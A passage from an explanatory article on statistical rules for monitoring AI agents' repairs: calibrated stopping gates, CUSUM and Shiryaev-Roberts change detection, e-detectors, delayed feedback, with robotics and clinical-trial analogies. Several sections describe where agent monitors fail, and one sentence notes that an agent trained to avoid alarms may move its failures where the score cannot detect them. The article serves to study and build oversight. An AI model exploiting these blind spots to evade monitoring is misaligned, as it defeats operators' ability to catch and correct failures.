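| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

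Average recall on the test runs stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every case. Setting the same requirement at all six gates saved at most 8.3%, so most of the benefit comes from choosing well which gates are strict and which are lenient. The policy in BAGEN, which stops when the model declares its task impossible, also saves tokens, but operators cannot choose in advance how many successful runs to lose.

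The activations contained information that was not yet visible in the agent's behaviour. Ruan and colleagues compared them with a scorer based on behavioural signs such as error messages, output length and the model's confidence in its own words. In the first round, this scorer did little better than chance. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, it saved 9.9% of tokens at 95% recall, compared with 41.6% for the activations. The behavioural signs were deliberately simple, so a more sophisticated monitor might narrow the gap. Operators who use a model through a commercial interface usually must rely on behavioural signs, because they can't read its activations.

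These models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which is very small for an agent today, and the environments are much simpler than a production service. In a harder test on simulated household tasks, the weakest model succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs. With so few successes for calibration, the gates stopped almost no runs and saved 4.3% of tokens at the 90% target. This errs on the side of safety, but the method therefore helps least with the agents that fail most often.

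It is also unclear how well the method would work for fixes. An agent's activations may reveal early that it is confused about its task. However, a competent agent can restart the right server for good reasons and the restart can still fail. The agent's activations cannot reflect that failure until it has read new data from the service.

### How many runs a guarantee needs

To certify a rule, the operators fix it completely and then apply it to n new successful runs. Suppose that it abandons none of them. If its true recall were only 98%, this would happen with probability 0.98ⁿ. Ruling that out with 95% confidence requires 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

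n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3,

so the operators need 149 successful runs. Certifying 99% recall takes 299. A better scorer can't lower these numbers, because even a rule that never abandons anything needs as many runs to prove that it is safe. If the rule abandons one of the successful runs, the requirements rise to 236 and 473.

The next table compares the minimum number of successful runs required for three guarantees. The first holds only on average over possible sets of recorded runs, as in the ranking argument. The second holds with 95% confidence. The third uses E-valuator's settings, which assign nine tenths of the limit to α and one tenth to δ, and its count excludes the runs used to train the classifier.

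| False-alarm limit | On average | With 95% confidence | E-valuator's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 116 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 343 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 765 |

These are bare minimums. A threshold set from so few runs equals the highest score among them, so one successful run with an unusually high score can make the rule miss most failures.

Collecting 299 successful runs would take about 740 incidents at the lowest repair rate in SREGym and about 381 at the highest. An agent that handles one incident a day would need about one to two years, and by then the operators will probably have replaced the model and changed the service. Injecting faults is faster, but the resulting runs may not resemble real incidents. For simple health probes, the SPRT takes much less time to set up, because a few days of ordinary monitoring provide thousands of readings from a healthy service.

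### Limits on false alarms and limits on misses

Robot engineers have a similar problem, but their failures are also expensive to record and hard to list in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successes. It scores how unusual the robot's situation is compared with successful demonstrations. The threshold changes during the task because some stages vary more than others. Calibration again uses one maximum per run, the largest deviation of each recorded success from the average successful run.

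With a 5% false-alarm limit, the best scores averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector flags and the share of successes that it does not flag, so guessing would give 50%.

The detector in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did much better on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot. Its threshold for each task was the highest score in 19 successful runs. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 306 of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. On average, it raised the alarm 0.98 seconds after the failure began. With a fixed camera and the same calibration method, it caught only 46.2% of failures, so the false-alarm guarantee is very little indication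 of how many failures a detector will catch.

The detector also caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers induced but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. Tests with injected faults, such as those in SREGym, may therefore overstate how well a rule detects real failures.

Limiting missed failures requires records of failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated drone flights and stops any that look unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at each stop, and later raises an alert if the drone comes within a threshold distance of any stored state. It sets this threshold by measuring the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour and picking one of the largest. With N unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or 3.8% for the 25 flights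 in one experiment.

Repeated checking makes it harder to guarantee few false alarms but easier to guarantee few misses, because each extra check gives a successful run another chance to cause a false alarm and a failing run another chance to be caught. Feldman and colleagues therefore only have to calibrate the system for the moment when a person would have stopped the flight. Any earlier alert can only lower the miss rate, so their guarantee covers the whole run. It places no limit on false alarms, just as FAIL-Detect's guarantee places none on misses.

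When an agent is reliable, failures take longer to collect than successes. If 78.5% of fixes work, it takes about 24 incidents to collect the 19 successes needed for a 5% false-alarm limit, and about 88 to collect the 19 failures needed for a 5% miss limit. Because only 21.5% of fixes fail, a 5% miss limit means that at most about 1.1% of all fixes would fail without an alarm.

Operators with records of both successful and failed runs can calculate two thresholds for the same score. The false-alarm limit sets the lowest acceptable threshold, and the miss limit sets the highest. If the first is below the second, any threshold between them meets both limits. Otherwise, the score does not separate failures from successes well enough, and the operators must relax a limit or find a better score.

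### When future runs differ from the recorded ones

All of these guarantees assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. The tests of E-valuator met this assumption by design, because they drew the calibration and test runs at random from the same dataset. Ruan and colleagues tested their gates on new tasks, but in the same environments. In practice, the process that produces the runs changes over time. Ward and colleagues say the guarantee may not hold for a deployed robot because of hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment or in operators' behavior.

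Xu and colleagues also tested failure detectors under changed conditions. Robots had to fold a towel that started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or wipe up a spill with a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. The robots still succeeded in some runs, but their movements were often slow or jerky. Most detectors performed worse with thresholds from the original conditions, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but the researchers had to collect those runs first. A small shift of the camera in simulation did much less harm, so not every change requires new calibration.

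A web service can change in the same way. If all the recorded fixes were made on quiet nights, a working fix made during heavy traffic may produce more failed probes than any recorded fix did, and the agent will abandon it.

The miss-rate guarantee has a different weakness, which is that it can fail when the calibration data lacks a type of failure that occurs later. Feldman and colleagues showed this with drones that could crash into either of two groups of pillars. They set a miss limit of 5% and calibrated the system on crashes from both groups, in equal shares or in a ratio of one to three. The miss rate then stayed near 5%, however often each type of crash occurred later. When the calibration data contained only one type, misses rose sharply as the other became more common. The records therefore need to include every important type of failure, but the proportions don't have to be exact.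 A stopping rule calibrated only on runs that crashed servers would give little protection against a fix that silently corrupts data.

The agent's behaviour can also change in response to the rule. Feldman and colleagues simulated a drone whose original controller crashed in 52% of flights. When they made the controller steer around states that the system considered unsafe, it still crashed in 32%, mostly near the corners of obstacles, where the system had little data. Crashes fell to 14% when they left the controller unchanged until an alert and then switched to a backup that followed earlier safe flights. If developers train an agent to avoid alarms, its failures may similarly move to situations where the score can't detect them.

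Recalibration has the same problem as a timeout based on the agent's own log, because the records leave out the runs that would have succeeded if the rule hadn't stopped them. If operators recalibrate on the remaining successes with the same 5% limit, the true false-alarm rate will rise from 5% to about 9.8%, and rise again with each recalibration. To prevent this, operators can let a random sample of flagged runs continue where that is safe, and record how they end.

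## Change-point detection for fixes that fail later

A restart can clear a fault for an hour or a week before the fault returns, as in SREGym's metastable failures. A fix can also start to do harm long after the agent has accepted it, for example when a larger cache slowly fills a server's memory. The agent has a record of when it applied the fix but can't predict when or whether the fix will fail. Statisticians call that unknown moment a *change point*, and a detection rule must allow for a change at any time.

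### Why a test reacts slowly to a relapse

Suppose the agent leaves the e-process from the running case switched on. While the service is healthy, the log score falls by an average of 0.368 per probe, so after one good day (1,440 probes) it is near −530. If the service then relapses, the score rises by 0.511 per probe and takes about 1,047 probes, or more than 17 hours, to reach 4.6. Each healthy hour adds about 43 minutes to the delay.

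More sophisticated tests can also take longer to detect a change that follows a long healthy period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this on simulated data with a test that compares new readings with a healthy reference sample. The median delay was 24 observations when the data changed immediately and 216 when the change came after 4,000 healthy observations.

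### CUSUM

E. S. Page published the standard remedy in 1954. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, uses the same log likelihood ratio as the SPRT but never lets the score fall below zero. In the running case, the agent adds 1.609 after a failed probe and subtracts 0.588 after a successful one. If the result is negative, it resets the score to zero. It abandons the fix when the score reaches a threshold h. With ℓₜ for the log likelihood ratio of the probe in minute t, the rule is

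Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from W₀ = 0.

The reset discards evidence that the service used to be healthy, which has no bearing on whether it has broken since. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), describes the score as the largest log likelihood ratio the agent could get by choosing the starting point of the relapse with hindsight. The last time the score was zero is therefore the best estimate of when the relapse began, which an engineer who takes over will want to know.

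### Shiryaev-Roberts

The *Shiryaev-Roberts* procedure also considers every possible starting point, but it adds up their likelihood ratios instead of taking the largest. The agent can update the sum with a single multiplication per probe:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (likelihood ratio of probe t), starting from R₀ = 0.

In the next table, the service relapses after minute 5. CUSUM uses the threshold h = 9.32, and Shiryaev-Roberts uses the equivalent 11,110, since ln 11,110 = 9.32.

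| Minute | Probe | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | fails | 1.61 | 7.8 |
| 3 | succeeds | 1.02 | 4.9 |
| 4 | succeeds | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| 5 | succeeds | 0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | fails | 1.61 | 16.8 |
| 7 | fails | 3.22 | 89 |
| 8 | succeeds | 2.63 | 50 |
| 9 | fails | 4.24 | 256 |
| 10 | fails | 5.85 | 1,283 |
| 11 | succeeds | 5.26 | 713 |
| 12 | fails | 6.87 | 3,572 |
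| 13 | fails | 8.48 | 17,867 (alarm) |
| 14 | succeeds | 7.89 | |
| 15 | fails | 9.50 (alarm) | |

The isolated failure in minute 2 has no lasting effect on CUSUM because three successes bring the score back to zero. After the relapse, Shiryaev-Roberts raises the alarm two minutes before CUSUM. With equivalent thresholds, it can never raise the alarm later than CUSUM, because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. For the same reason, it will raise more false alarms.

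### Average run length

For these rules, the usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the mean number of probes before a false alarm if the fix keeps working. A short argument shows how the threshold controls it. Imagine that a new gambler arrives before each probe with one dollar and starts betting that the fix has failed. The Shiryaev-Roberts value is the gamblers' combined wealth. If the fix works, all the bets are fair, so the expected combined wealth equals the number of dollars brought in, which is the number of probes so far. If T is the time of the alarm and the threshold is γ, then

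average run length = E[T] = E[R at time T] ≥ γ.

CUSUM with the threshold h = ln γ never raises the alarm earlier, so its average run length is also at least γ. The table's threshold therefore guarantees an average of at least 11,110 probes, or 7.7 days, between false alarms. This may still be too short for an agent watching many fixes. With 50 accepted fixes, the guarantee allows about six false alarms a day.

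The argument assumes that the likelihood ratio is right, which it isn't when failures cluster. In the earlier example of clustering, this CUSUM would average only a few hundred probes between false alarms, or a few false alarms a day for each fix. The earlier correction, in which the agent counts a result that follows a failure as no evidence, still works.

### Lorden's bound

The more a relapse changes the readings, the faster a rule can detect it. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D, measures this difference as the average log likelihood ratio per reading after the change. In the running case, D is 0.511, the average rise per probe already calculated for a failed fix. If the relapse leaves the readings unchanged, D is zero and no rule can detect it from those readings.

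Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large γ, no rule with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case mean delay much below

ln γ / D.

The worst case covers both the time of the change and the readings before it. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) explains the formula by noting that the rule needs ln γ units of evidence to raise the alarm, and each reading after the change supplies D units on average. Lorden also showed that CUSUM comes close to the bound when γ is large. According to Xie and colleagues, later work proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every false-alarm rate.

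For the running case, the formula gives 9.32/0.511, or about 18 probes. One failed probe can push the score at most 1.609 past the threshold, so the mean delay after a relapse is at most about 21 probes, even if the score starts at zero. The rule of four failures in a row, which has the same average run length, takes 30 probes on average.

| Average run length of at least | Failures in a row | Probes to detection | CUSUM, probes to detection |
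|---|---|---|---|
| 1,110 (18.5 hours) | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 11,110 (7.7 days) | 4 | 30 | 18 |
| 111,110 (77 days) | 5 | 62 | 23 |

The CUSUM figures ignore overshoot, which adds at most three probes. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.5 probes to CUSUM's delay but roughly doubles the simpler rule's delay. At the shortest run length the two delays are similar, so an agent that can tolerate a false alarm every day gains almost nothing from CUSUM.

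The guarantee is also conservative for CUSUM. With a standard correction for overshoot, its true average run length at this threshold is near 70,000 probes, or seven weeks. If operators trust the figures 0.1 and 0.5, they can lower the threshold to about 7.4, which keeps the average near 11,110 probes and cuts the delay to about 15. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) recommends Shiryaev-Roberts when operators have neither a good model nor a long healthy record for tuning the threshold, because it is faster and has the same guarantee. When operators can tune both procedures, the choice depends on which delay matters. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes CUSUM as optimal for Lorden's worst-case delay and Shiryaev-Roberts as optimal for a particular average of the delay over all possible times of change.

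A mild relapse takes longer to detect. If the service fails 30% of its probes instead of 50%, D falls to 0.154 and the bound rises to about 61 probes. With one probe per minute, no rule with this average run length could reliably detect such a relapse within half an hour.

In practice, a poor score can delay detection by more than the bound suggests. Itkin used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up mid-answer. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens on average, the bound on the delay was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed features took 41 tokens. A neural network that learned its own score took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, but no detector caught even a third of the cases. Counting missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which captured only about 22% of the divergence in the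 features. The 1.3-token bound is also uncertain, because Itkin calculated the divergence using the same assumption of normally distributed features that made the first CUSUM slow.

### Average run length and the chance of ever giving a false alarm

A rule with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a rule could depend on a coin toss, abandoning the fix at the first probe on heads and at probe 22,219 on tails. Its average run length would be 11,110 probes, but it would abandon half of all working fixes within a minute.

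CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts don't behave like this. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that with the thresholds above they also satisfy

P(false alarm within t probes) ≤ t/γ.

With γ = 11,110, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.5% in the first hour and 13% in the first day. Operators can also use the inequality to set the threshold. If the agent watches each fix for one day and may abandon at most 1% of working fixes, γ has to be 1,440/0.01 = 144,000. The average delay is then about 23 probes instead of 18. If the agent decides when to stop watching based on what it observes, for example when a new release replaces the fix, the bound still holds with the average watching time in place of t.

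Some operators may want a stricter guarantee, that the probability of *ever* giving a false alarm is at most α. To provide it, a rule must require more evidence as time passes. A rule that stayed equally sensitive would have roughly the same chance of a false alarm every week, so a false alarm would eventually become certain.

In terms of the gamblers, they can no longer bring a dollar each. All of them, including those who have yet to arrive, must share one dollar. Their combined wealth is then an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 1/α. But a gambler who arrives at minute t may have received little more than 1/t of a dollar, so the evidence after a relapse at that time must make up a factor of about t. On the log scale this adds ln t to the requirement. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector can avoid this cost, even if it knows both distributions exactly.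 For relapses at the least favourable times, the delay is of order

ln(t/α) / D.

With α = 0.01, the delay is about 17 probes for a relapse after an hour, 23 after a day, 30 after a month and 35 after a year. This increase is small compared with the 17-hour delay of the ordinary e-process after one day. Operators who need the stricter guarantee can therefore have it with fairly little extra delay, as long as the rule restarts its evidence at every probe.

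*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) recommends the stricter guarantee when the consequences of a false alarm are unacceptable, and the average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable. Waking an engineer unnecessarily every few weeks is usually tolerable, but automatically reversing a database migration because of a false alarm may not be.

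### E-detectors

The gamblers' argument needs only one property of the bets, which is that they don't favour the gamblers while the fix works. Shin and colleagues turned this into a general method. An *e-detector* is a non-negative measure of evidence M that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

whenever the fix keeps working, for any rule τ by which the agent might stop. If the agent raises the alarm when M reaches γ, the average run length is at least γ. Operators can build an e-detector by starting a new e-process at every probe and adding them up. It doesn't require independent readings or a known distribution.

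Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at first −1 or lower. They then looked for a rise above +1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. An agent could monitor response times in the same way if requests time out after 30 seconds, because every reading then has a known maximum. Operators would need to specify the highest acceptable average, but not the shape of the distribution.

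An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an agent that doesn't know how badly the service will relapse can combine one built for a 30% failure rate with one built for 50%. The average is always at least half as large as either of them, so it needs at most ln 2 = 0.69 more units of evidence than the better one, or about 1.4 extra probes if half of the probes fail.

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions further. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes the need to say in advance which readings are healthy. Its detector raises the alarm only when there is strong evidence against every distribution that could explain all the data without a change. This suits a measurement that could move in either direction, such as server traffic, which may rise or fall when routing breaks.

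Bhattacharyya and Ramdas assume that readings are independent but nothing about their distribution before or after the change. Their detectors rank each new reading among the earlier ones, and every rank is equally likely until the change. Earlier methods of this type could have delays proportional to t, the time before the change, or to √γ when the average run length was fixed at γ. For late changes, the new detectors reduce these delays to about ln t/D and ln γ/D, and the paper proves that no detector can do better in that setting. The change must come late because the detectors have only the earlier readings as a reference for healthy behavior, and a fix that relapses after ten minutes provides very few of them.

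Liu and colleagues instead use a separate healthy sample, which an agent could collect before the incident. They tested their detector on a stream of photographs that suddenly became corrupted. When the corruption began after 8,000 clean images and both methods had 1,000 reference images, their detector's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older test.

Some limits on detection apply to every method. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives the exact condition under which one detector can find every change on a list. There must be a countable collection of patterns in short blocks of readings, such as "at least three failures in ten probes", and for every change on the list, at least one of these patterns must be more probable after the change than under any healthy distribution. The condition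 fails if operators define "healthy" so broadly that it includes a mild relapse. It also fails if a fix corrupts data while the health probes continue to succeed, in which case the agent needs a different signal.

The result relies on the bound t/γ for early false alarms. Ramdas constructs a case in which the readings don't satisfy the condition, yet a rule meets the average-run-length requirement and detects changes within two readings on average. Operators who compare detectors only by average run length and delay could be impressed by a rule that is useless in practice.

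### CUSUM monitors on language-model agents

The agent's own behaviour can also change, for example when it starts to loop halfway through a repair. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM monitors on 2,823 agent runs from three software frameworks, three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a known step in many of the runs, Dubey deliberately caused a failure such as a loop, a series of tool errors, a change of goal or corrupted tool results.

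The monitor reads a record of each step: the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next record, and the size of its error measures how surprising the step was. The monitor then accumulates the surprise:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ).

zₜ is the surprise relative to healthy runs, and κ is a small allowance that pulls the score back to zero when nothing is wrong. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each type of data and raises the alarm when the largest one crosses the threshold. Because the surprise is not a likelihood ratio, the usual guarantee for the threshold ln γ does not apply. Dubey set the threshold from the highest scores of healthy runs.

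Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless detector, which judges each step by its distance from healthy steps. Over 1,002 runs with deliberate failures, the monitor's advantage grew with the number of steps remaining after the failure began. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher with at most three remaining steps, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. This fits the theory, since the monitor needs time to accumulate evidence. However, the two detectors differ in more than memory, and Dubey found that keeping separate sums for each type of data accounted for most of the monitor's margin over other designs.

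Many agent failures are too short for this advantage to matter. In another research group's collection of runs, 61% of the 771 failures ended within three steps of starting, and the monitor detected only 4.8% of all failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. A health probe doesn't have this problem, because it keeps producing readings after the agent has finished.

The monitor's dependence on calibration is a more serious weakness. When Dubey calibrated it on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. The probability that it scored a random failed run above a random healthy one was 0.527, little better than guessing. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, that probability rose to 0.885. An operator who upgrades the agent's model should therefore expect to collect new healthy runs before relying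 on such a monitor. For changes during operation, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends suspending old calibration guarantees after an alarm and rebuilding them under the new conditions.

A language-model judge did not solve the problem either. Dubey first simulated a system in which the monitor refers uncertain cases to a judge, assuming that the judge would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When Dubey tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts, it detected 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. With these measured rates, the combined system achieved 43% of the detection that judging every step would provide, compared with 82% under the assumed rates. The judge and the monitor missed different kinds of failure. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases of corrupted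 context, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in the same set of runs.

### Checks that need no calibration

Dubey also wrote two simple programs that check facts instead of looking for unusual behaviour, and neither has a threshold to calibrate. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned. The other confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

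On the same runs, the recalculation alone caught 60% of failures, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Since Dubey had designed the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, 120 later runs on new tasks provide better evidence. In the later runs, the two checks together caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Applied unchanged to the model on which the uncalibrated monitor had failed, they caught all 110 failures, with no false alarms in ten healthy runs.

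These tasks suit such checks because each has a total that a program can recalculate. The checks can't detect a wrong but plausible number in the tool results. For a fix, the nearest equivalent is to read back a setting or software version and confirm that it is still what the agent left in place. If another process had reversed the fix, the agent would find out without waiting for probes to fail. It would still need CUSUM to detect a service that relapses with all its settings intact.

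Dubey then tested whether detection could lead to repair. For 55 runs with wrong answers, the software returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered information and let it continue from there. Dubey included plain retries as a control because trying again sometimes works by luck.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (control) | 16% |
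| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Giving the agent the name of the failed check was the only method that beat the control significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. Across all 120 runs, it raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without making any correct answers wrong. It is surprising that giving the agent the values didn't help more, since 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total.

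Retrying was much less useful when the fault lay outside the agent. In 25 live runs with deliberate failures, the software attempted a repair after each of the behavioural monitor's 21 alarms. Retrying fixed four of the five cases in which the goal had changed, but no other kind of failure. When the tools were broken, a retry returned the same broken results, so the software stopped those runs and escalated them. It ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

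## Feedback that arrives late

In the running case so far, the first probe after the restart already reflects the restart's effect. Three kinds of delay can prevent this. The fix may be slow to take effect, as when a rollback needs ten minutes to reach every server. The monitoring system may take ten minutes to report a change that has already happened. Or the outcome that matters, such as whether a memory leak returns within a week, may become clear only long after the agent has to decide.

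A slow report can trigger a timeout just as a slow fix can. In the earlier example, an extra ten minutes of either raises the share of working fixes that the 12.3-minute timeout abandons from 8.6% to 63%, so the deadline has to be ten minutes later.

If each probe is stamped with the time it ran, a ten-minute reporting delay postpones a sequential test's decisions by ten minutes but doesn't change them, because the agent can discard probes from before the restart. If the agent sorts probes by arrival time instead, ten probes of the broken service will count against the fix, just as they do when the fix is slow to take effect.

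A slow report also delays a change-point detector by ten minutes. A slow fix can trigger a false alarm if the agent starts the detector too early. With the threshold of 9.32 from the earlier CUSUM example, about 18% of working fixes trigger a false alarm within the first ten minutes. The agent can avoid these false alarms by starting CUSUM only after it accepts the fix.

If an outcome takes a week to arrive, the agent can't use it in any of these rules to judge the current fix, so it needs an earlier measurement as a substitute.

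### A ten-minute lag in the running case

Suppose the restart works but its effect takes ten minutes to appear. The first ten probes still fail half the time, and each adds 0.511 to the log score on average. The mean score after ten probes would be 5.1, past the SPRT's upper boundary of 4.55. Adding up the probabilities of the possible probe sequences shows that an agent using this test abandons 66% of these working fixes within ten minutes and about 68% eventually, compared with 0.6% when there is no lag.

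Some of this problem affects every rule, because a slow fix looks like a failed one until it takes effect. A rule that has abandoned 95% of failed fixes by a given minute has also abandoned 95% of the working fixes that have yet to take effect. If the time to take effect is exponential with a mean of five minutes, 13.5% of working fixes are still pending at minute 10, so a rule that has abandoned 95% of failed fixes by then has a false-alarm rate of at least 12.9%. To keep that rate below 1%, the rule has to wait about 23 minutes to reach 95%. The 12.3-minute timeout is shorter only because the assumed costs justified more false alarms.

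### Hold-offs and models of the lag

The simplest remedy is a *hold-off*, a period after the fix during which the rule ignores the data. With a ten-minute hold-off, the SPRT regains its usual error rates for any lag of up to ten minutes, but every decision comes ten minutes later. If the hold-off lasts only five minutes and the lag is ten, the test still abandons nearly 30% of working fixes.

Operators who know how lags vary can build that knowledge into the test. Suppose half of working fixes take effect immediately and half after ten minutes. The agent calculates the probability of the probe results under each lag, then averages the two to get their probability if the fix works. During the first ten minutes, the likelihood ratio can't rise above 2, because half of working fixes would not have taken effect yet. But the agent can still accept a fast fix then, after seven straight successes.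 The 1% limit on false alarms now applies to the average over both lags, so the rate for slow fixes alone could be about 2%.

If the agent knows only that the lag is at most ten minutes, it can use a hold-off for abandoning the fix and a separate test for accepting it. The acceptance test starts a new inverse likelihood ratio at each possible onset, from minute 0 to minute 10, and averages the eleven ratios. If the fix has failed, this average is still a fair bet, so accepting the fix when the average reaches 20 limits the chance of missing a failure to 5%. The table gives approximate average times in minutes.

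| Method | Abandon a failed fix | Accept a fix that acts at once | Accept a fix that acts after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute hold-off | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Two known lags, equally likely | 18 | 11 | 21 |
| Unknown onset within 10 minutes | 20 | at most 16 | at most 26 |

Modelling the lag thus saves little time on failed fixes. It mainly helps the agent finish sooner with fixes that work quickly.

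Whichever method it uses, the agent should watch for harm from the first minute. It can run a separate e-process that compares the failure rate before the restart, 0.5, with a worse rate such as 0.9. Each failed probe multiplies the evidence of harm by 1.8, and each success multiplies it by 0.2. If the restart takes the service down completely, the evidence passes 100 at the eighth probe, before the hold-off ends.

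### Patients already in the pipeline

Researchers have studied delayed outcomes most thoroughly in clinical trials. Many trials have planned interim analyses and stop early if the answer is clear, which reduces the average number of patients. But when the outcome takes months to measure, the trial keeps recruiting in the meantime, so some patients have joined but have no result yet. These are called *pipeline* patients.

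Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, describe an example trial that recruits eight patients a month and has an outcome measured after one year. The trial has analyses planned after 66, 134 and 200 patients, while a trial with a single analysis would need 196. By the time the first 66 patients have results, another 96 have joined, and if the trial then stops, those 96 have been treated needlessly.

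With steady recruitment, the number of pipeline patients is the recruitment rate multiplied by the delay, up to the trial's maximum size. Mukherjee and colleagues added these patients to the expected size of trials with two to five analyses and calculated how much of the saving from early stopping remained. With a 24-month recruitment period, a two-month delay removed 21% of the saving in trials with two analyses and 34% in trials with five. When the delay exceeded a quarter of the recruitment period, at least half of the saving was lost. Losses were larger when recruitment sped up over time, because more patients joined during each delay.

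When results arrive late, a trial designed to allow early stopping can need more patients than one with a single analysis. Mukherjee and colleagues examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months and measure their symptoms after 24 weeks. Its registration does not give the number of analyses, but a standard design with three analyses matches the planned size. By the time the first 74 patients had results, the trial would have recruited the other 146. A trial with a single analysis would have needed 214 patients.

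These losses are in the number of patients; early stopping still shortens the trial on average, even with a long delay. For an agent, too, the effect of a delay depends on whether it keeps acting while it waits. If it has restarted one server and is waiting for the result, the delay only takes up time. If it restarts 40 servers at one per minute and each takes ten minutes to show a result, it will have restarted 20 by the time the first ten have reported. A harmful fix would then have reached twice as many servers as the agent has evidence about. The agent can limit this by pausing after the first ten, but the repair will take longer.

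A trial must also decide what to do with results from pipeline patients, which arrive after the decision to stop. Hampson's doctoral thesis, *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, notes that standard designs leave these results out, although a filing for regulatory approval may have to include them. In a paper with the same title, Hampson and Jennison designed a test that uses them. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* (2024) describes the test as using one set of boundaries to decide when to stop enrolling patients and a separate critical value to reach a conclusion once the pipeline results are in. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, even the best design of this type loses some of the benefit of early stopping when outcomes are late.

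An agent whose probe results arrive ten minutes late could divide its decision in the same way. By the time the SPRT reaches its upper boundary, ten more probes have already run. The agent could stop making changes at once, wait for those ten results, and abandon the fix only if at least three are failures. A working fix would meet that condition 7% of the time, so false alarms would fall from 0.6% to about 0.04%. But 5.5% of failed fixes would not meet it, so missed failures would rise from 3.5% to nearly 9%. The operators could offset that increase by lowering the first boundary, but they would still have to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth ten more minutes of outage.

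### Effects that emerge late

Some treatments are slow to act. Cancer immunotherapy must first stimulate the patient's immune system, so survival may be the same with and without it for months. Cai and Pan (2025), in *A Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Randomized Immunotherapy Trials*, cite a lung-cancer trial in which the two groups' survival curves overlapped for about 2.5 months and a melanoma trial in which the benefit appeared after about four months.

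A futility rule can end such a trial too soon. *Designing Group Sequential Clinical Trials When a Delayed Effect Is Anticipated* (Magirr and Jiménez, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial based on a real lung-cancer study. After 122 deaths, the survival curves had barely separated and the test statistic was −1.22, far from the −2.78 needed to show a benefit. After 170 deaths it was −2.72, past the new threshold of −2.44, and the trial succeeded. A strict futility rule could have stopped it at the first analysis. Magirr and Jiménez add that such a rule may save little, because by then the trial has usually recruited most of its patients.

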